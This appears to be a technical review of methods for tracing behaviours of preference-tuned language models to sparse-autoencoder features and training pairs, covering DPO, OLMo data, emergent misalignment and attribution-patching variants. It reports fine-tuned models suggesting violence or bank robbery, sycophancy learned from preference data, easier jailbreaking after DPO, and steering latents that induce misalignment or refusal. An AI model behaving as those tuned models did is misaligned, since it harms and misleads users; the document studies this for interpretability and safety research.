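# Attributing the behaviour of preference-tuned language models to internal features and training data

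## Preference tuning, internal features and the two questions of attribution

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word is. Developers turn such a network into an assistant through several stages of training. In preference tuning, one of the last stages, they train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. This often teaches the model unintended behaviours, such as flattering users or adding elaborate formatting to plain answers. Attribution is the attempt to trace such a behaviour to properties that the network represents internally and to the training examples that taught the behaviour.

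Part of the difficulty is that a preference label records which response was preferred but not why. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) point out that a single number has to represent many separate goals, such as helpfulness, honesty and safety, so training also rewards any property that merely tends to accompany the preferred responses. They say the results include over-stylised text and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

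### From pretraining to preference pairs

Training starts with pretraining. Developers run a very large body of text through the network and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that define it, so that it gives more probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, class this as self-supervised learning, because the text itself supplies the right answers and nobody has to label it. The resulting model also gives a probability to a whole response. The logarithm of that probability, called the response's log-probability, is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. It is a negative number, closer to zero for more likely responses, and most of the mathematics of preference tuning uses it.

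A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the log-probability it assigns to those responses. Preference tuning usually comes next. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

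Suppose a prompt asks whether ordinary sunglasses are enough for watching a solar eclipse. The chosen response warns that they are not, explains why, and lists two safe alternatives under a bold heading. The rejected response says in one sentence that dark sunglasses will do. The labeller presumably cared about the user's eyes, but the chosen response is also longer, has a list and a heading, and contradicts the user's idea. The label is equally consistent with a preference for any of these differences. Accidental differences cancel out over many thousands of pairs if they are random, but if chosen responses are longer more often than not, training on the pairs also rewards length.

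### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

Learning from comparisons requires some assumption about how the comparisons come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and lets the probability that a labeller picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ depend only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

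The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

The older way to use this model, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. Developers first train a separate reward model on the comparisons. Then they train the language model to write responses with high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The best solution to the second step has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

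$$r(x,y) = \beta\,[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \text{ref}(y \mid x)] + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

where $\pi$ is the tuned model and ref the reference model. Two responses to the same prompt share the last term, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so the term drops out. What remains is the margin $m$, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on it directly:

$$m = \beta\big[(\log \pi(\text{chosen}) - \log \text{ref}(\text{chosen})) - (\log \pi(\text{rejected}) - \log \text{ref}(\text{rejected}))\big]$$

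$$L = -\log \sigma(m)$$

Each inner bracket is the amount by which tuning has raised a response's log-probability. The margin compares the two amounts, and $\sigma$ turns this into the probability of the observed label. The negative logarithm makes the loss $L$ large when that probability is small.

Before the first step of training, the model and the reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training moves the log-probability of the chosen response from −40 to −38 and that of the rejected one from −35 to −45. The chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 10, so the margin is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 and the loss is about 0.26. The chosen response's log-probability is now 7 above the rejected one's, but the loss depends only on the changes from the reference model, not on this gap. The margin would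 also be 1.2 if the chosen response had lost 2 and the rejected one 14. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making both responses less likely, in which case the probability goes to text that appears in neither.

The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.2 requires a relative change of 12 in log-probability, compared with 2.4 when $\beta = 0.5$. The gradient of the loss shrinks as the margin grows, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

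### OLMo and its preference data

To study how a set of preference pairs changed a model, a researcher needs the pairs, the model before tuning and the model after it. Developers who publish only the final parameters provide only the last of these. The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are the main exception in this field. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) released OLMo 2, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, with its training data, code and thousands of intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The public checkpoints include one from after SFT and one from after DPO. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes the way models use what they represent, includes OLMo models for this reason.

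The preference data for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 covers 366,700 prompts. Walsh and colleagues generated responses with a pool of 20 models, added some from development versions of OLMo 2, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. For each prompt, they paired the response with the highest average rating, as the chosen one, with a rejected one picked at random from the rest. DPO on these pairs raised the model's average over ten benchmarks from 51.4 to 55.9. The largest gain, from 10.2 to 27.9, was on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares whole answers with those of a competitor. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 61.

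In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built part of the successor's preference data more simply. The set for their reasoning models has 200,000 prompts. In each pair, the chosen response comes from Qwen3 32B, a fairly strong model, and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a very weak one. No judge compares the two. The idea, called delta learning, is that the gap in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. Consistent with this idea, further SFT on text from Qwen3 32B made the model worse, while DPO on the pairs raised the 7B model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.1 to 72.7.

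This recipe complicates attribution because the label means "the larger model wrote this", so the signal includes every difference between the two models' writing, wanted or not. Bhalla and colleagues found that training on Dolci, the Olmo 3 preference data, left a model easier to jailbreak (to talk out of its safety training) than it was after SFT. Olmo 3's own safety scores are mixed. At the DPO stage, the 32B conversational model's score fell from 92.1 to 88.9, while the 7B model's barely changed, from 89.5 to 89.9.

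The same pairs can also have different effects on different models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. At first, DPO on the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs made the model less accurate than the SFT checkpoint, which did not happen when the developers applied the recipe to an ordinary dense model. The run succeeded after they switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the sub-networks. So what a pair taught can be determined only for a particular model and training run.

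### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model computes a vector for each token, called an activation. OLMo 2 7B has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. A single number in the list is seldom meaningful on its own. Many researchers work from the hypothesis that a property such as "this text is Python code" or "the speaker is flattering someone" corresponds to one direction in the space of activations. They call such a direction a feature.

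The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, give the plain version. An encoder turns the activation $a$ into a much longer list of strengths $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

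ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. It has a strength, which varies from token to token, and a fixed decoder direction, which is its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, which pushes the SAE to describe each activation with few latents.

In a toy example, activations have two numbers and there are three latents. "Apology" has the direction (1, 0), "agreement with the user" has (0, 1), and "computer code" has (−0.6, −0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions and there are no bias terms, the activation (0.5, 2) gives apology a strength of 0.5 and agreement a strength of 2. Code comes out negative, so ReLU sets it to zero. The sum 0.5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) equals the original activation.

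Researchers can then intervene on the activation while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to it. Adding 3 times the agreement direction gives (0.5, 5), and if the latent does represent agreement, the text that follows should become more agreeable. Ablation removes the latent's contribution, so setting agreement to zero leaves (0.5, 0). Mean ablation instead sets the latent to its average, say 0.2, which gives (0.5, 0.2) and stays closer to the activations the model normally computes.

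Real dictionaries are far larger. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used one with 2.1 million latents for a single layer of GPT-4o. Researchers name latents after the dictionary is trained. They look at the passages that activate a latent most strongly and write a description, or have a language model write it, so a label like "agreement with the user" is a hypothesis. Steering too strongly makes the output incoherent, so Wang and colleagues increase the strength only as long as at most 10% of responses are incoherent.

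### Emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence connecting latents to unwanted behaviour comes from studies of emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for enslaving humans. Wang and colleagues got a similar result by fine-tuning a model on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for ten ways to make money fast, it listed robbing a bank first.

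Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, define emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that results from fine-tuning, appears on prompts and in content outside the domain of the training data, and is not just a loss of capability. A model that gives bad medical advice after being trained on bad medical advice does not meet this definition. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and scored the change in misalignment from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst attainable). Average scores for each model ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on capability tests, so some of its score may reflect lost capability. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalises so broadly.

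The effect suits attribution research because the behaviour is so different from the content of the training data, and because researchers can easily make a control by training a second copy of the model on the same prompts with good answers. However, the standard demonstrations use supervised fine-tuning or, in some cases, reinforcement learning, so their findings about features may only partly carry over to DPO.

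Wang and colleagues found a latent they call the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misbehaviour. Steering toward a desirable trait can also reduce misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%, and steering it toward honesty lowered the rate to 21–24%, depending on the method.

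### Which features, and which examples

Suppose that a tuned model assures a user that a false belief is correct. One can ask which features produced this response and which training examples taught the model to respond this way. Feature attribution addresses the first question by estimating how much each feature contributed to the output, and it might show that an "agreement" latent contributed most. Data attribution addresses the second by estimating the contribution of each training example, which gives a list of preference pairs. A developer can then ablate the feature or steer against it while the model runs, or drop or relabel the pairs and train again.

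Answering one question does not answer the other. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on activations from pretraining text because they guessed that the features that matter form at that stage. If so, later training data mostly changes how strongly the model uses features it already has. An example can then strengthen the "toxic persona" feature without containing anything toxic, as the car advice did.

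Both questions are about causes, but correlation is much easier to measure. For features, the easier measure is the activation difference, which compares the model before and after tuning on the same prompts to find the latents whose activation strength changed most. However, tuning changes many things at once, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) warn in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the latents that changed most "need not cause the behavior of interest".

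Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) show in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that a latent can differ greatly in activation between misaligned and benign models without causing misalignment. They compared misaligned models with benign counterparts and ranked latents by activation difference. Most of the top 200 had no evident connection to alignment and tracked things like conversation layout or particular tokens. They then picked about 30 latents per model from the rankings, mainly because their descriptions sounded relevant, and steered with each. One in five of these induced misalignment, and a latent's rank did not correlate with its effect. Latents drawn at random from the top 200 almost never induced misalignment.

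Steering is an intervention, so it gives causal evidence, but only that a feature *can* produce a behaviour. Testing whether the feature was responsible in a given model requires removing it, and the two tests can disagree. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, Vetter and colleagues found that the latents that best induced misalignment in an aligned model did not consistently realign misaligned models when subtracted.

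Attribution to training data can also mistake a correlate for a cause, in this case a text's resemblance to the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activate the misalignment latents, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. The documents came from a stand-in corpus, since the models' developers do not disclose their pretraining data, but the result still shows that text can strongly activate a feature without reliably teaching a model to act on it.

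A direct way to test whether a training example contributes to a behaviour is to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Doing this for each pair is impractical when there are hundreds of thousands of preference pairs, so researchers estimate the effect instead. Influence functions, for example, use gradients to predict the effect of giving one example a different weight.

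## Estimating a feature's effect from one backward pass

Testing a feature by ablation needs no retraining, but each latent needs its own run of the model, and a dictionary can hold millions. The usual shortcut is to estimate every latent's effect from one gradient.

### From mean ablation to a first-order estimate

Dupre la Tour and Mossing start from an exact quantity. Take a prompt and a completion that shows the behaviour. The completion's loss $L$ is its negative log-probability, in nats (the unit that natural logarithms give). Let $a_t$ be the activation at prompt token $t$ in some middle layer, $d$ a latent's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, and $\bar a$ the average activation over a large set of prompts. The dot product $a_t \cdot d$ measures how far the activation extends along the feature. Mean ablation resets this one number to its average and leaves everything at right angles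 to $d$ unchanged:

$$a_t' = a_t - \big[(a_t - \bar a)\cdot d\big]\,d, \qquad \Delta L = L(a_t') - L(a_t)$$

A positive $\Delta L$ means that the completion is less likely without the feature, so the feature was helping to produce it.

Computing each $\Delta L$ takes a forward pass, or one run of the model over the text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use a dictionary of 2 million latents, and each latent has a separate $\Delta L$ at each token, so a 200-token prompt would take 400 million passes for a single completion. Studying neurons, the individual units inside a network's layers, raises the same problem. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token for the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt.

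The shortcut treats the loss as a straight line near the current activation. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$, a vector that gives the rate at which the loss rises with each number in the activation. A first-order Taylor expansion says that for a small change $\Delta a$,

$$L(a_t + \Delta a) \approx L(a_t) + g_t \cdot \Delta a$$

Ablation changes the activation by $-[(a_t - \bar a)\cdot d]\,d$. Putting this in place of $\Delta a$ gives the estimate

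$$\Delta L \approx \delta = -(g_t \cdot d)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d\big)$$

The first factor is how strongly the loss responds to the feature, and the second is how far the feature is above its usual level. Neither $g_t$ nor $a_t$ depends on the latent, so one forward pass gives the activations and one backward pass gives the gradients at all tokens. Each latent then requires two dot products. Running 400 million passes is infeasible, but for 2 million latents and activations of 4,096 numbers, the dot products take about as much arithmetic as two forward passes of an 8-billion-parameter model.

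The same formula works with other replacement values. In activation patching, researchers replace an activation with the model's activation on a second prompt, chosen so that the right answer differs. Replacing $\bar a$ with the second prompt's activation gives a first-order version called attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed. It needs two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass. Most tests of the first-order approximation use attribution patching.

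The estimate uses the projection $a_t \cdot d$ and ignores the SAE's encoder, so it can give an inactive feature a nonzero score when directions overlap. In the toy dictionary, "agreement" is at (0, 1) and "computer code" is at (−0.6, −0.8). If the activation is 2 above its mean along agreement and at its mean otherwise, and the gradient is (0, −0.1), agreement scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.20. Code scores 0.08 × 1.6 = 0.128, even though ReLU has set its strength to zero, because its direction is nearly opposite to agreement's and removing one removes part of the other. The Taylor expansion does not cause this problem, since exact mean ablation along the code direction would have it too.

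Because the directions overlap, their scores are also not shares of a total. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to first order, the effects of orthogonal parts of an activation add up to the effect of replacing the whole activation. Two million directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions cannot all be orthogonal, so their scores count some effects several times. Even when the parts are orthogonal, one part can have a larger effect than the whole if the others have opposing effects. A very high score therefore does not prove that a latent isolates the behaviour.

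### Averaging over tokens and prompts

A single $\delta$ describes one latent at one token, so it can reflect an accident of wording. Since a latent stands for the same property wherever it occurs, Dupre la Tour and Mossing average its scores over all tokens of the prompt and then over many prompts that lead to the same behaviour. (They also subtract the score for a contrasting completion, which is part of the choice of loss.) Older attribution methods that score raw inputs can't average this way, because the tenth word of one prompt doesn't correspond to the tenth word of another.

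Averaging signed scores lets opposite effects cancel. A latent that scores +0.2 on half of the prompts and −0.2 on the other half averages to zero. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, which would give this latent 0.2. This makes sense for finding which components matter at all. The sign matters when tracing a particular behaviour, because a latent that makes flattery more likely on some prompts and less likely on others is a poor explanation of flattery.

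### A feature that could cause an output and one that did

Suppose that a model has flattered a user and that two latents have these values on the prompt:

| | Gradient along the feature | Activation above its mean | Score $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | −0.08 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| Latent B | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating latent A should raise the loss by about 0.20 nats, which multiplies the completion's probability by $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82. Ablating latent B has no effect, because B is already at its average. But B is better for steering. Adding 2.5 units of B's direction would lower the loss by about 1 nat and make the completion 2.7 times as likely, while adding the same amount of A would lower the loss by only 0.2 nats. Ranking by gradient therefore puts B first, because it picks out features that could produce the completion, whether or not they were active. Ranking by attribution puts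 A first, because it also requires that the feature was active and so picks out features that did contribute.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* is a small study that ranks latents by gradient alone, and its results fit this description. The researchers used Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, and a known direction at layer 15 whose presence makes the model refuse. They computed the gradient of that direction's strength with respect to the activations at layer 5 and took its dot product with each latent's decoder direction. When the prompt asked for a strategy for hugging someone, the top latents concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. Adding any of these latents made the model refuse, and the refusal matched the latent's subject. Without steering, the model answered the prompt, so none of these latents had caused a refusal.

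The same distinction explains why attribution suits on-policy completions, which the model under study has sampled itself. When a model writes a flattering answer, something in its activations on the prompt led to that answer, and attribution estimates what. One can also compute $\delta$ for an answer that a person or another model wrote. It then shows which features raise or lower the probability the model assigns to the text, but it can't explain why the model produced the text, because the model didn't. Other models wrote most of the responses in OLMo 2's preference pairs, so attribution on those responses describes how features affect the probability OLMo 2 assigns to them, which may differ from how features affect what it writes.

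### Where the straight line fails

The estimate is good only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual activation and the baseline. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ from the Bradley-Terry model, for example, is steep around 0 and nearly flat beyond about 5. If the input is 6 and the baseline is 0, the slope at the input is about 0.0025, so the estimated effect is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015. The true change, from $\sigma(6) = 0.998$ to $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, is 0.50, which is more than 30 times larger. Using the slope at the baseline instead gives 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, which is three times too large.

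This is saturation, and it can occur in many places in a language model. Attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier tokens, uses weights that flatten out near 0 and 1. The loss itself can also saturate. If a model chooses between two next tokens with probability $\sigma(6)$ for the one it wrote, the first-order estimate of the increase in loss from resetting that 6 to 0 is again 0.015 nats, but the true increase is 0.69. This is a problem for on-policy completions, because a model often gives the tokens it writes a probability near 1. The refusal study, which used borderline requests that the model accepts, suggests a similar problem, that the gradient probably carries less signal on prompts the model already refuses.

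Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the function right after a feature does not predict the error. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole path from that neuron to the output. In three model families, the path's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. A correction based on the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

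### Integrated gradients

If one gradient is unrepresentative, the obvious repair is to take several along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient over the straight line from the baseline to the actual value. For coordinate $i$ of the activation,

$$\text{IG}_i = (a_i - \bar a_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\big(\bar a + \alpha(a - \bar a)\big)\,d\alpha$$

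In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Three are enough for the sigmoid. The slopes at 1, 3 and 5 are 0.197, 0.045 and 0.007, and multiplying their average, about 0.083, by 6 gives 0.497, against a true change of 0.498. Whole networks need more points. Sundararajan and colleagues used 20 to 300 gradient evaluations to attribute a prediction to pixels or words, and studies of language models often use about ten.

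Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores of all coordinates add up to the difference between the output at the actual value and the output at the baseline. In the formula above, this difference is the loss with the features minus the loss without them, so its sign is the reverse of $\delta$'s. Completeness holds when all coordinates move from baseline to actual value together. Moving them together also saves compute, because with ten points, ten forward and ten backward passes score every feature. But each score is then the feature's share of a joint change, which can differ from the effect of ablating that feature alone.

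A function from the same paper shows the difference. Its output is the smaller of two features, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with values 1 and 3 and baselines of 0. Along the joint path $x_1$ is always smaller, so it receives a score of 1 and $x_2$ receives 0. But setting $x_2$ alone to 0 also reduces the output from 1 to 0, so a researcher using these scores to choose which features to ablate would miss $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues note that another method, which averages over all orders of switching the features on, gives each feature ½. They call a preference between the two results somewhat subjective.

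They also prove that their method is the only one in its class that satisfies a list of reasonable axioms. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also don't require the method to agree with single-feature ablation.

If only one feature is moved at a time, the integral equals that feature's exact effect, given enough points. But each feature then needs its own series of passes, which gives up most of the computation the gradient saved. Zhang and Wang estimate that using ten points for each attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out attention) takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more. An SAE dictionary has far more latents than a model has heads.

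### AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues keep the single gradient and fix two situations in which it misses important components. They call the result AtP\*.

The first is saturated attention. To set its attention weights, a model compares the current token's query vector with each earlier token's key vector, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. When only one key changes, that key's weight is exactly a sigmoid of its score, so the example above applies. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. In the example, it would multiply the true change of 0.50 by the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight. Making this correction for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

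The second source of error is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the straight-line approximation makes the indirect effect 10% too large, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, and the component drops far down the ranking. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute scores. When it blocks the layer that the indirect effect passes through, the score is the full direct effect of 1.00, which raises the average. A model with 32 layers needs 32 extra backward passes, or about half that if intermediate results are reused.

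In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, most of the improvement for attention came from the first fix. The second mattered mainly on single prompts, because the near-cancellations differ from prompt to prompt and averaging over prompts already removes many of them. The attention fix applies only to the queries and keys themselves, but an SAE latent at a middle layer influences attention in every later layer through many queries and keys. The original form of AtP\* therefore improves the estimate less for such a latent than for an attention head.

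### Relevance propagation

Relevance patching, or RelP, changes the backward pass itself. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs at each step. The formula for the score stays the same, with the coefficient in place of $g$. The rules amount to treating parts of the computation as constants:

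- Many models use the activation function SiLU, $x\,\sigma(x)$. RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ constant, so the coefficient is $\sigma(x)$ instead of the slope. At $x = -1.28$, the function is at its minimum of −0.28 and its slope is 0, so the gradient estimate relative to a baseline of 0 is 0. RelP's is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is exact.
- Layer normalisation divides an activation by a measure of its own size. RelP holds the divisor constant.
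- Some layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the same activation. If a feature of strength $s$ contributes $3s$ to one and $4s$ to the other, the product is $12s^2$. At $s = 1$ the slope is 24, although removing the feature changes the product by only 12. RelP halves the coefficient.

These rules are exact in such examples because the baseline is 0. With a mean or a second prompt as the baseline, they are also approximations, though often better ones than the gradient. They take the same amount of compute as attribution patching, but someone has to choose rules for each architecture. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a related objection to relevance propagation, that two networks which compute the same function can receive different attributions if their internals differ. This objection is serious when the aim is to explain a function from input to output, but it seems weaker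 here because the internals are the object of study.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) goes further in holding parts of the model constant. It freezes the attention weights and neuron activations, and follows each part of an activation forward through the network without using gradients. The parts then add up exactly to the original activation, but the calculation leaves out any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends.

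### How accurate the estimates are

| Method | Cost of scoring all features on one prompt |
|---|---|
| Exact ablation | one forward pass per feature and token |
| First-order estimate | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, joint path, ten points | ten forward and ten backward passes |
| AtP\* | first-order cost, less than two forward passes, and one backward pass per layer |
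| RelP | same as first-order |

(With a second prompt as the baseline, each of the approximate methods needs one more forward pass.)

Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. Attribution patching matched exact patching well on attention outputs in most models, with a correlation of 0.98 in GPT-2 Small. It did badly on the outputs of MLPs, the layers of neurons between the attention layers, where the correlation was 0.20 in GPT-2 Small and 0.006 in GPT-2 Large. RelP raised these to 0.99 and 0.96. RelP also improved the correlation in all eight models for the residual stream, which is the running sum of all layers' outputs and a common place to train SAEs. In the largest model, Qwen2-7B, that correlation rose only from 0.23 to 0.55, so RelP's success in GPT-2 is weak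 evidence that it works as well in current models.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found the same division on a benchmark with four models. Methods that did poorly differed from the best ones in their results for MLPs, but hardly at all for attention heads. The paper's method uses gradient descent to learn a ranking of components, training directly for the top components to preserve the model's output when the others are patched. It scored 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The paper shows that a single step of this training gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients, which suggests that further steps can correct errors that a fixed formula leaves in place. However, the method takes thousands of training steps, and integrated gradients did about as well on a second measure, which rewards small sets of components that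 preserve the right answer.

Zhang and Wang averaged the error over the five attention heads with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. For Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching was off by 20% on the two-person sentences and by 53% on factual recall. In GPT-2, integrating over ten points for each head cut the error on the two-person sentences from 18% to 3%. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the error only fell from 52% to 41%. This small improvement is surprising because integration along a path that moves one head should converge on the exact answer. Either ten points are too few there or the comparison has some other source of error.

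One proposed warning sign that a first-order estimate is unreliable is the size of the next term in the Taylor expansion divided by that estimate. Computing it takes one extra backward pass per component. For the sigmoid at 6, the ratio is about 3, a clear warning. Adding the next term raises the estimate only from 0.015 to 0.059, so on a deep plateau one also has to split the path into steps. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of the flagged estimates were that far off.

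Repaired methods can disagree with each other. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) scored the same examples with joint integrated gradients and with RelP, on six tasks and five models. The average rank correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.36. They then took the top 10% of heads and MLPs for each example and kept those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples. The two methods' selections had an overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either), whereas the selections for two different tasks, both scored with integrated gradients, had an overlap of 0.56. Part of the disagreement may arise because one method divides up a joint change and the other approximates single replacements, but a feature's exact position in either ranking still means little.

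Attribution methods have been tested much less on SAE latents than on heads and neurons. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model, Jafari and colleagues found that RelP and ten-point integrated gradients selected sets of latents that preserved the model's behaviour about equally well. Nearly all of these tests measure the probability of a single next token and use a carefully matched second prompt. A flattering answer runs to hundreds of tokens, and the baseline for attributing it is an average over unrelated text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the plain first-order estimate in that setting, then test the selected latents by steering.

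Kramár and colleagues recommend working down the ranking of estimated effects and measuring the true effect of each top component, which removes false positives with little extra computation. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) does this in models tuned with ORPO, another method that learns from preference pairs. It uses attribution patching to pick five attention heads in each important layer, then exact patching to measure what those heads contribute to refusals. False negatives are harder to catch, because a feature that scores near zero on a plateau, where the gradient is almost flat, is never measured exactly. To check for these, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components that the ranking left out. If the output barely moves, those components probably have no large effect, and the results give a statistical upper limit on the size of any effect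 that was missed.

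## Which loss to attribute: one completion, a pair, or a preference objective

An attribution score describes only the scalar whose gradient was used to compute it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines attribution as the first-order effect of a stated edit on a stated output. For an edit $\Delta$ to the activations $H$ and an output $F$, it is the average of $\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)$ over prompts. Mean ablation specifies the edit, but the researcher still has to choose $F$.

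In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating one latent raises this to 0.403, so the latent was suppressing the answer. The extra 0.054 must come from other continuations, but a score computed from "Turkish" alone can't show which ones. For short answers like this, the gradient usually predicts at least the direction of an effect. Across four model-SAE pairs, it gave the right sign for 91–97% of the single-latent ablations that had any effect.

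For a preference-tuned model, $F$ could be the log-loss of one completion, the difference between the log-losses of two completions, or the loss used in preference tuning. The DPO loss gives the same scores as the difference, multiplied by a weight for each pair.

### One completion or the difference between two

Suppose a user writes that people use only 10% of their brains and asks how to unlock the rest. The model sometimes plays along and sometimes corrects the user. Three latents might have these scores on the prompt (the numbers are illustrative, in nats):

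| Latent | Flattering answer | Correcting answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 1.90 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| Request for advice | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Agreement with the user | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.90 |

Attributing the loss on the flattering answer alone ranks neuroscience first, because an answer about brains is hard to predict without it, but this doesn't explain the flattery. Attributing the difference in loss between the flattering and correcting answers ranks agreement first, partly because agreement makes the correcting answer less likely.

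The loss of a completion $C$ is $-\log \pi(C)$, so the first-order score of a latent with direction $d$ at prompt token $t$ is

$$\delta(C) = \big(\nabla_{a_t}\log\pi(C)\cdot d\big)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d\big)$$

A language model reads from left to right, so its activations on the prompt are the same whichever completion follows. Both completions therefore share the factor $(a_t-\bar a)\cdot d$, and the attribution difference is

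$$\delta(C)-\delta(C') = \big(\big[\nabla_{a_t}\log\pi(C)-\nabla_{a_t}\log\pi(C')\big]\cdot d\big)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d\big)$$

This estimates how much ablating the latent would lower the log-odds of $C$ against $C'$. Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample both completions from the model under study and expect whatever they share to matter less in the difference.

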